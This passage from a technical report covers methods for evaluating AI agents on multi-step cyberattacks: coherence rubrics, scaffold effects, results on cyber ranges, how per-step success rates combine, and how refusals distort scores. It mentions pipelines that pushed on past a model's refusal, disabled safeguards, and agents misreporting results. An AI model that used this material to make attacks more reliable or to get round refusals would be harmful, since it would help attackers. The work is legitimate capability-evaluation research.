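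| Consistency with known facts | Actions that conflict with something already in the log | It keeps writing to a disk that it has found to be full |
| Persistence of the goal | Actions that serve the goal, out of all actions | It starts sorting the owner's photographs |
| Recovery after failure | Failures after which it corrects the step, tries another way or drops a dead end, out of all failures | It repeats a failed command without changing anything |
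| Stopping when done | Runs that end at the right point, with a true account of the result | It copies everything again after a successful check, or announces a backup that does not exist |

To use these measures, the evaluator has to know what the test machines contain and when each fact first appeared in the log. An agent's wrong claim about a disk contradicts a known fact only if the log already contained the correct answer; otherwise it is a bad guess.

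Persistence should also be judged by the information available at the time. Searching a folder that turns out to be empty may have been sensible, even if it looks pointless afterwards. An evaluator who judges with hindsight will mark down exploration, which every attacker on an unfamiliar network has to do.

Short runs can also look more coherent than long ones, because an agent that gives up after two commands has had little chance to contradict itself or repeat a mistake. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of failures of each kind along with the number of opportunities for them.

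### Who keeps track of the plan

These measures reveal less about a model when the scaffold does more of the work. In a fixed pipeline, people set the order of the steps, and the scaffold passes on each result. The 2025 ransomware prototype was close to this design, so a run could reach encryption even after the model had refused an earlier task. Much of the coherence in such a run comes from the people who wrote the pipeline. The model still has to correctly use the results it receives, but a perfect score for persistence or stopping provides almost no information about the model.

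In a free agent test, the model gets a goal, a budget and a machine with some tools, and has to plan and remember for itself. All five measures then reflect the model's ability, but they usually also reflect other parts of the test setup, such as the scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such test in which the scaffold compacts the record of a long run so that the model can keep working. If compaction drops a password that the model found hours earlier, the model will seem to have forgotten it. An evaluator can only tell whether the model or the scaffold lost the password by saving what the model could see at each step.

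*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a result can depend on which parts of an attack are left to the model. The researchers built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. In one version of the test, the model typed its own commands, with instructions the researchers had written with an expert's help. In the other, called Incalmo, the model only chose among broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carried them out and recorded what they found. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks when it typed its own commands and on 37 when it used Incalmo. It captured nothing of value on the other three in either version.

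Part of the gain from Incalmo, perhaps a large part, came from fidelity rather than coherence, because Incalmo also gave the model components that worked. When Singer and colleagues had language models carry out the individual tasks in place of the ordinary programs, the models did not do them well. An evaluator could separate the two effects by testing one version that keeps the record for the model but leaves it to type its own commands, and another that supplies the working components but leaves the model to keep its own record.

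The result with a structured scaffold still matters for judging open-weight models. Incalmo succeeded on most of the networks even with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. A user who downloads a model that plans badly can pair it with a scaffold someone else wrote, so the model may be able to help with more than its poor score without one suggests.

### Why agents lose the thread

Singer and colleagues also read the logs to find out why the free agents failed. They took ten of the networks, wrote a reference solution for each, and ran most systems five times per network. They then sorted the best free agent's tasks by hand. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks were irrelevant, meaning a successful attack did not require them.

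That definition relies on hindsight, so the figures probably overstate the incoherence. In one successful Incalmo run, the model took over a web server that turned out to give it no route further into the network, then tried another. Applied strictly, the definition would count that first takeover as irrelevant too. Other actions were more clearly irrelevant. One system often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine, which no defender was monitoring.

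Even when a task was relevant, the agent often got the commands wrong. The paper's text says this happened in 6% to 41% of relevant tasks, but a caption gives the same figures as a share of all tasks. If half the tasks were irrelevant, 41% of all tasks would be 82% of the relevant ones.

Counts like these also overrepresent early failures. An agent that fails to get into the first machine never reaches the later steps, so we can't tell from the log whether it would have stayed coherent there. The open-weight models that the team tried, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3, did not follow the instructions or run commands correctly, so their runs provided little evidence about coherence.

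Agents probably lose track of their plans partly because they collect so much text. In one run, the free agent issued 108 commands and produced a record of about 158,000 characters. One command returned over 30,000 of those characters, mostly file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long records make it hard for a model to keep to a high-level plan. The logs are consistent with this explanation, but the comparison with Incalmo can't confirm it because Incalmo changed both the record-keeping and the execution.

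In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in penetration tests on practice machines. They tested three general-purpose models (versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) and three agents, each built from several cooperating parts. All are now outdated, but the kinds of failure they showed are still useful to know. Agents looped most often when their parts did not share what they had learned. They repeated commands that had already succeeded and restarted tasks without considering the earlier result.

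The team attributed 68% of the looping to missing stop conditions in the chain of prompts, 22% to parts of the system that did not share their state, and 10% to the model's tendency to repeat safe steps. By this count, the scaffold's design caused 90% of the looping. These percentages depend on judgement, however, and a loop can have more than one cause. For example, a missing stop condition leads to a loop only if the model also fails to notice that it is repeating itself.

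Huang and colleagues then added five aids, including a shared memory, messages between the parts and a planner that could revise its plan. Their results suggest large gains, but the figures are poor evidence of how much any one aid helps. For each of the three agents, the baseline and the five separate gains add up to exactly 100%. For example, one agent starts at 25.9% of subtasks completed and gains 12.3, 15.6, 14.1, 27.1 and 5.0 points. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to add up to exactly 100% for all three agents. The figures look more like a fixed total that the team divided among the aids.

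The study also counted how often a person had to step in, which more evaluators should do. On tasks involving Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across a company network, GPT-4 needed no interventions and one of the multi-part agents needed 20. A run that a person has rescued several times should not count as the model's own work, because the person may have supplied the coherence at each intervention.

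Dividing the work among several copies of a model can help if they check what they pass on. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team on 25 hacking exercises, using four different models. The team's agents had separate roles, such as gathering evidence, planning and carrying out the plan. One agent checked the results, and only findings that passed went into the team's lasting memory. With the same tools and matched budgets, the team succeeded more often and more consistently than the single agent, with larger gains on exercises that required several steps.

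Qi and colleagues argue that a single agent seldom recovers once it starts to drift, because nothing challenges its working theory. They also treat their result as a lower bound on how much teamwork would help in a full intrusion. This second claim is less certain because their exercises involve no movement between machines, and a larger operation would give the agents more to coordinate but also more chances to pass on a mistake.

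In *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular also reports that models commonly do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. The company concludes that testing tasks individually underestimates operational risk. But if such tests miss these failures, they should overestimate the risk.

Newer models do better on whole scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges (91%) at least once. Because the 59% is an average over attempts, the difference between the two figures does not measure a loss of coherence.

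### Results on "The Last Ones"

The best public record of autonomous agents attempting a long attack comes from a cyber range that AISI calls "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model must reach a protected database and extract sensitive data from it. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens.

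AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete run. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported the first complete run by an open-weight model. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights.

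| Model | Weights | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Closed | Not given | 6 of 10 |

By July, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them finished 7 out of 10 runs. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cyber tasks even at release.

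Ten runs give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. At the 95% confidence level, a model with no complete runs in ten, such as Opus 4.6, could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. Kimi K3, with one complete run, could have a rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even the rise from 3 to 6 complete runs between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, since two models that each finish 45% of their runs would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A real improvement is more plausible because the newer version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never finished it.

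Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the April version of the model got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. The same caution applies to any long range, since a model can fail before it reaches the part the range is named for.

It is also hard to tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI notes that the record of steps can't show whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A model may also run out of tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit.

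To find out why a model stalled, evaluators could restart it at that point with a short, accurate summary of what it had found. If it then completes the step, it probably had the skill but had lost track of what it was doing. If it keeps failing, the step itself is probably too hard. Any restart gives the model another try, so a fair comparison would also restart it equally often with its original, cluttered record. Evaluators could also complete the difficult step for the model and see whether it carries on sensibly.

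Each run also has to start from a clean copy of the range. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using what a different model had already achieved on the same system. In a test, such leftovers would give the second model credit for steps it never took. They would also make it look good at using earlier results, even though another model had produced them.

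### A range with no planned route

AISI built The Last Ones around a deliberate route to the goal, so its steps can be numbered. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a better-protected network without such a route. The model was told only to gain administrative control of the network's research section.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 73% under these conditions.

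Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI's technical report, which the article quotes, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "combined what they learned across systems". This describes coherence only qualitatively. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had concluded from a different set of ranges that leading systems varied greatly from run to run and struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in. Neither problem stopped the two Astra models from finishing Zero Energy.

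The runs did not test the whole intended attack, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start, without first taking over a machine at the edge of the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. All three are closed OpenAI models, so the runs are not evidence that any open-weight model can stay coherent for that long. AISI plans to test other developers' models.

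Removing the planned route makes a complete run better evidence of planning, because the model can no longer succeed by following a prepared trail. It also leaves the evaluator without a numbered list of steps for scoring an incomplete run. The evaluator can still define milestones by the state of the network, such as control of any machine in the research section, as long as every plausible route passes through them.

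### Steps completed and runs finished

The share of runs that finish is the clearest measure of a whole campaign, but no model finished a run of The Last Ones before April 2026. Counting completed steps still showed that the models were improving and where each one stopped.

The average number of steps can hide large differences between runs. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but it finished one run and Opus 4.6 finished none. Kimi K3's ten runs averaged 17 steps, or about 170 in total, and the complete run accounts for 32 of those. The other nine therefore stopped at about step 15 on average, slightly earlier than Opus 4.6. By the same calculation, the seven incomplete runs of the April version of Mythos Preview stopped at about step 18 on average, so its lead over Opus 4.6 came mostly from the runs it finished.

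Partial credit can also give a substantial score to a model that never reaches the goal. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, awards credit for each stage in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on it but did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's score is still informative about its skill, though all of it comes from partial progress.

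Steps also differ in difficulty and usefulness. On The Last Ones, AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which prevents a cluster of easy steps from counting for too much. On other networks, counting every machine a model takes over rewards dead ends, like the web server in the Incalmo run. A stricter rule would give credit for a step only if a later step uses its result. This rule gives no credit for the last step a model completes before it gets stuck, so it works best alongside an ordinary count of steps.

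An evaluation also has to define when a campaign is finished. Singer and colleagues counted a run as a success if it captured at least one critical asset. One of their networks, modelled on the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax, had 48 databases, and data from any one of them was enough. They separately reported how much each system captured. A stricter goal, such as reaching all 48, would be a much harder test of persistence, because the model would have to keep track of which ones it had already reached.

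The most useful report would give the share of runs that finished, the furthest milestone each run reached, and whether each incomplete run ended because of an error, a refusal, an exhausted budget or a decision to stop. With ten runs per model, all of this fits in a small table, from which readers can calculate the averages.

### A minimal rubric

Milestones measure how far a model got, but not whether it stayed coherent along the way. The rubric below is a new combination of the five measures and needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

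1. Before the run, the evaluator writes down the goal, the facts planted on the network, and the conditions under which the model should stop.
2. After the run, someone who will not be rating it removes the model's name from the log and sets aside the ending.
3. A program draws 20 of the model's actions at random from each run, along with ten failed actions, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. Two raters work separately. For each of the 20 actions, they decide whether it needed an earlier result and used the right one, whether it conflicted with a fact already in the log, and whether it served the goal given what the model knew. For each failure, they decide whether the model responded sensibly.
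5. The raters then read the ending and decide whether the model stopped at the right point and described the result truthfully.
6. The evaluator publishes the counts for each measure and the agreement between the raters. A third person settles the disagreements.

Raters see the ending last because a successful outcome can make everything before it look purposeful. They have to work from samples because the logs are so long. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, far more than two people could read. Raters still need to be able to search the whole log, since the result that an action should have used may have appeared hours earlier. A program can do some of the work, such as finding commands that a model repeated unchanged.

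The raters' agreement can be summarised with Cohen's kappa. If p is the share of items on which they agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 200 actions, 20 from each of ten runs, served the goal. Both say yes to 150 and both say no to 20. They disagree on the other 30, and each says yes to 15 of those. They therefore agree on 170 of the 200 actions, or 85%. Each rater said yes to 82.5% of the actions, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.825² + 0.175², or about 71%, of the time. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which means the raters achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

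Kappa can mislead when one answer is very common. If both raters say yes to 190 of 200 actions and each says no to a different five, they agree on 95% of the actions, but kappa is slightly below zero because they never agree on a failure. Contradictions may be rare even in a poor run, so the evaluator should publish all four counts: both yes, both no, and each kind of disagreement.

Raters can also agree on a wrong judgment. The evaluator can check for this by planting faults in some correct logs, as Mohammadi did with the simulated support desk. For instance, changing a machine's name in one command makes that command use the wrong earlier result. If the raters miss half of these planted faults, the true number of such errors is probably well above the number they report.

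The 200 actions aren't independent observations, because a model that misremembers something early in a run may repeat the error many times. The evaluator should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the variation between the ten runs. The evaluator also shouldn't add the five measures into one score, because a model that stays on course but fails after using one wrong password could then rank above a model that wanders, corrects itself and finishes.

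## Combining phase scores into a result for the whole attack

Averaging the phase scores is a poor way to get one number for the whole attack. In the ransomware study, the larger gpt-oss model succeeded in every run of five of the seven tasks on the personal computer. In the other two, it copied files out in 70% of runs and read them in 20%. The mean of the seven rates is 84%, but if the attack requires reading the files, at most 20% of runs can have completed it.

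If every step is necessary and the steps are independent (success at one does not change the chance of success at another), the chance of completing them all is the product of the rates:

1 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.14

The estimated joint success, meaning the share of runs in which every necessary step succeeded, is 14%. This estimate counts reading the files as a necessary step, but it may not be one. Raz and colleagues' prototype carried on after refusals, and an attacker who only wants copies of the files does not need the model to read them. Without that step, the estimate is 70%.

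The table gives the same calculations, in percentages, for both models on all three machines. The calculations use the rates as published, although the rates for picking files conflict with the file counts. The ranges show the possible rates of joint success in the recorded runs if the steps were not independent.

| Model and machine | Mean | Reading required: product (range) | Reading optional: product (range) |
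|---|---|---|---|
| 120B, PC | 84 | 14 (0–20) | 70 (70) |
| 120B, server | 84 | 8 (0–10) | 81 (80–90) |
| 120B, controller | 91 | 40 (40) | 100 (100) |
| 20B, PC | 87 | 32 (10–50) | 35 (20–50) |
| 20B, server | 91 | 50 (40–70) | 50 (40–70) |
| 20B, controller | 91 | 51 (40–70) | 57 (50–70) |

The means are all between 84% and 91%, so they hide most of the differences. The products are higher for the smaller model on every machine if reading is required, and for the larger model on every machine if it is optional. Evaluators should therefore decide which steps are necessary before they see the results.

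### Limits that hold without independence

For n necessary steps with success rates p, the ranges in the table come from this rule:

max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ smallest p

The upper limit on the success rate for the whole attack is the success rate of the weakest step, since a run that fails there is not complete. The lower limit assumes that failures at different steps occur in different runs wherever possible. On the personal computer, the larger model failed to read the files in 80% of runs and to copy them out in 30%. These add up to more than 100%, so every run could have contained a failure, and the lower limit is zero.

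The model read the files in two of the ten runs and failed to copy them out in three. Those three could include both, one or neither of the two runs in which it read the files, so the rate of success at both steps was 0%, 10% or 20%. If the failures fell at random, the chances of these rates would be about 7%, 47% and 47%. Ten runs can't produce a rate of 14%, which is the average of the three possible rates, weighted by these chances.

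When only one step has any failures, the two limits are equal, so the joint success rate is known exactly. More often the limits are far apart. If seven steps each have a 90% success rate, the joint success rate can be as low as 30% or as high as 90%, and multiplying the seven rates gives 48%.

An evaluator can remove this uncertainty by publishing the outcome of every step in every run. For the ransomware study, this would have required a table of ten rows and seven columns for each model on each machine. Readers could also use such a table to recalculate the result with a different set of necessary steps.

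### Denominators that change along the chain

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the right answer even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate counts only the runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded. This rate is called conditional success. Suppose a model gets into a network in 50 of 100 runs and reaches a database in 40 of those 50. Its conditional success at the second step is 80%, so its joint success is 50% × 80% = 40%.

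The evaluator might instead report that the model reached the database in 40% of all runs. This is also true, but a reader who multiplies it by the first step's 50% success rate gets 20%, which is too low because it counts the failures at that step twice. A phase score is therefore hard to use unless the evaluator states which runs are in its denominator.

Scores from separate phase tests can't simply replace conditional rates. The 50 runs that got in may have been on easier networks, where the database was also easier to reach. If the model started inside all 100 networks, it might reach the database in fewer than 80% of them. Multiplying that lower rate by 50% would underestimate joint success.

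The same problem occurs with file counts. On the industrial controller, the larger model found 48% of the sensitive files and acted successfully on all the files it chose, so it affected 48% of the sensitive files.

An attacker who intended to reach all ten sensitive files on the controller would have reached about five, although Raz and colleagues write that "generated payloads almost always impact intended targets".

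### Long chains of steps

Small differences in reliability matter more as an attack gets longer. If p is the success rate at each step, the chance of completing n independent steps is pⁿ. The cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so a model needs a success rate of about 97.9% at each step to finish half its runs, and about 99.3% to finish 80% of them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with overall success rate s:

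number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of the table applies this with s = 50%.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 7 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 70% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 87% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 93% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 97% | 85% | 138 |

Halving the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of attack that the model can complete half the time, though the same improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps.

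The formula assumes that every step has the same success rate, that steps are independent, and that one error makes the whole run fail. The last assumption does not hold if the model can retry. If the scaffold detects every failure and gives the model one more independent try, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. The gain disappears if the model failed because it lacks the knowledge to do the step, or if the first failure alerted a defender.

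The independence assumption fails when steps share a cause of failure. Suppose a model classifies half of all runs as suspicious and refuses every step in them, but completes every step in the others. Each of the seven steps then has a 50% success rate, and so does the whole attack, but multiplying the seven rates gives 0.8%. The whole attack can also succeed less often than the product predicts. For example, a model that searches a machine thoroughly may do well at reconnaissance but use up the tokens it needs for later steps.

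### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) tested the simple formula against METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering but including some cybersecurity. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent's 50% time horizon would then be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks.

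A constant rate also predicts that the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it can complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a poorer match for the predicted factor of three.

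Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). An earlier reanalysis of METR's data had used a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and the best fit for every model had a falling rate. If the rate does fall, agents would do better on very long tasks than Ord had predicted, but worse on short ones. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

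However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within each task, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent completes each hour of work 90% of the time on easy tasks and 50% of the time on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Its apparent success rate per hour therefore rises from 70% in the first hour to 76% in the second and 81% in the third. This happens because the agent fails more of the hard tasks early, so a growing share of the tasks that remain are easy.

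Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like those fitted to METR's data can't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether it does. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours of work without a failure. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Two successes are as hard as one success at a task more than twice as long if the rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

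Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data. No model's 95% confidence interval was entirely on the side of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. The intervals from runs launched at different times were entirely on the side of a rising rate for all five leading models in the older release. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way, but for none of ten when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only the tasks on which people had been timed.

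These results are stronger evidence against a falling rate than for a rising one. Zhao's test assumes that runs of the same task are independent after accounting for its difficulty, which the data cannot confirm. The results may also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Separating the two explanations would require running agents on the same task at several lengths, which an evaluator of cyberattacks could do by ending an attack at different points along one route.

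METR's data give clearer evidence of shared causes. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that succeeds half the time across a set of tasks may therefore complete some nearly always and others almost never. If an evaluator averages a phase's success rate over several networks and multiplies it by the rates for other phases, the result can be badly wrong for every network.

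### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found a case in which reliability clearly falls during a task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. It had all the information and needed no plan, so the task tested only its ability to keep carrying out simple steps.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs of Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of error-free runs would have taken about 69 turns to fall below half.

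To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the record was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy from a long record, but not from a record full of mistakes. The open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they got worse as the researchers added errors.

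Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training these models to succeed at tasks made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the test removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so they handled each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that do not reason first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

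The task is artificial, and a total that goes wrong usually stays wrong, whereas an attacker can often correct a failed command. The researchers also report the effect in more realistic agent tests, but the models they tested are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. The experiment is still a reason not to multiply scores from separate phase tests, because each of those tests starts with a clean record. A model that reaches the same phase in a full campaign may have a long record that includes its own mistakes.

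### What ten runs can show

Even a correct formula requires accurate success rates, and ten runs give only rough estimates. If a model succeeds in all ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 69% to 100%. The larger model copied files out in seven of ten runs, which gives an interval of 35% to 93%, and the smaller model did so in five, which gives 19% to 81%. If the two models were equally good, their results would still differ by at least two successes about half the time. An evaluator would need about 93 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 50%.

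This uncertainty adds to that from the missing joint outcomes. If a full run requires reading, the larger model completed between zero and two of its ten runs on the personal computer. Zero successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of up to 31%, and two with a rate of up to 56%, so the published scores are consistent with any true rate from 0% to 56%.

Counting complete runs is a better way to combine the steps than multiplying the ends of their intervals. If a model passes all seven steps in all ten runs, the interval for joint success is 69% to 100%. Multiplying the seven lower limits gives about 7%, which is far too pessimistic because all seven true rates would have to be at their lowest at once.

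An evaluator who has only tested steps separately needs much more data to estimate success on a long chain. Suppose a model succeeds in 98 of 100 tests of a typical step. The interval for its true success rate is 93.0% to 99.8%. If the attack takes 32 such steps and they are independent, the model's chance of completing it could be anywhere from 10% to 93%. Ten attempts at the whole attack could easily give a narrower range.

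The runs also have to cover the situations the evaluator wants to generalise to. A hundred runs on one network can give a precise success rate for that network but little evidence about others. Zhao dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole families of related tasks when calculating the intervals, which widens them if results vary between families.

### Risk models that join the steps

Some researchers go further and combine the steps into an estimate of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. The work, led by the organisation SaferAI, applies the general method set out in the companion paper on quantitative AI risk modelling. Each model has four factors:

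expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The attack's chance of success is the product of conditional success rates, one for each ATT&CK tactic it needs. Experts estimate each rate assuming that the previous tactic succeeded. The product is exact if a tactic can succeed only after all the earlier ones have. Otherwise, multiplying the rates assumes that tactics before the previous one make no further difference, which may be wrong. For example, an intruder who starts with an administrator's password may find every later step easier.

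Where an attacker can try two methods and needs only one to work, the model combines them differently:

chance that A or B works = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If either of two methods would suffice and each works half the time, the formula for alternatives gives a 75% chance that at least one works. This formula also assumes independence. If the two methods always fail together for the same reason, the true figure is only 50%. Shared causes of failure make the formula for alternatives overestimate success and the product for necessary steps underestimate it.

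The models treat each tactic as a success or a failure, so they can't represent partial success, such as an attacker stealing half the files. They also use one probability for all the times an attack uses a tactic, so an expert has to estimate the chance that every move between machines succeeds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

The inputs depend heavily on judgement. For risk without AI, the team used data from past attacks where they could find it, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate the effect of AI, they described the hardest task that a hypothetical language model could solve on the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark, and asked how such a model would change each factor. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, which some of the attacks depend on.

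Nine experts made these estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the role of five experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

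Errors in a product multiply. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the estimate of expected loss would be too low by a factor of 37. In the team's comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

The team also saved effort by not asking the human experts about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Improving one such step can add little to the chance of a successful attack, but three steps at 85% all succeed together only 61% of the time. Making all three certain would increase the chance of a successful attack by 63% in relative terms.

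The results suggest that the AI systems of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would get in the way. These experts also often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. That part of the fall comes from the estimation method and is not evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

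Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They publish the figures so that experts can find the estimates they disagree with and replace them. Conditional success rates from a cyber range could replace some of the guesses about individual steps, but estimates of the number of attackers, how often they try and the damage they do would still need other evidence.

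## How refusals, fine-tuning and scaffolding change an open model's score

The success rates used in a risk model depend on both the language model and how someone ran it. Hortea and colleagues reversed the ranking of two small models by spelling out the steps of a task. Singer and colleagues increased Claude Sonnet 4's successes from 3 to 37 out of 40 networks by changing the scaffold. Refusals, further training, the number of tries and the required output format can also change a score substantially. The user of an open-weight model controls all of these and may choose differently from the evaluator.

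### Refusals and ability

In the 2025 ransomware study, Raz and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so the larger gpt-oss model ranked far below the smaller one at reading files. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a near-final version of the larger model never refused in OpenAI's own cyber tests.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. OpenAI used hacking exercises and simulated networks, whereas the ransomware task required the model to print files that might contain personal data. In the refusal Raz and colleagues published, the model's reasoning was mostly about private data. An evaluator therefore can't assume a model that cooperates in one phase will cooperate in the next.

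The remedy is to report three counts for each task: refused, attempted and failed, and succeeded. If a model refuses r of n tasks and succeeds at s, its success rate without refusals would lie between these limits:

s / n ≤ success rate without refusals ≤ (s + r) / n

The table applies this to two hypothetical models, each with 20 tasks.

| Model | Refused | Attempted and failed | Succeeded | Success on all tasks | Possible success without refusals |
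|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 40% | 40% to 90% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

Model B has the higher score, but model A may be much more capable. The limits assume that removing the refusals would not change how well the model performs on the tasks it already attempts.

In the ransomware study, the larger gpt-oss model succeeded at reading files in 23% of 30 runs. Without refusals, its success rate could have been anywhere from 23% to nearly 100%, so the study can't show which model is better at that task.

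When the scaffold retries, evaluators also need to count refusals for each attempt. The larger model often took several attempts to produce usable code for destroying files, partly because it refused, but its published score for that task is 100%. Evaluators also need to agree in advance on how to classify ambiguous answers. A model that replies "I can't do that" may be unable or unwilling, and a program with its harmful part missing could be a mistake or a partial refusal.

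### Which users refusals stop

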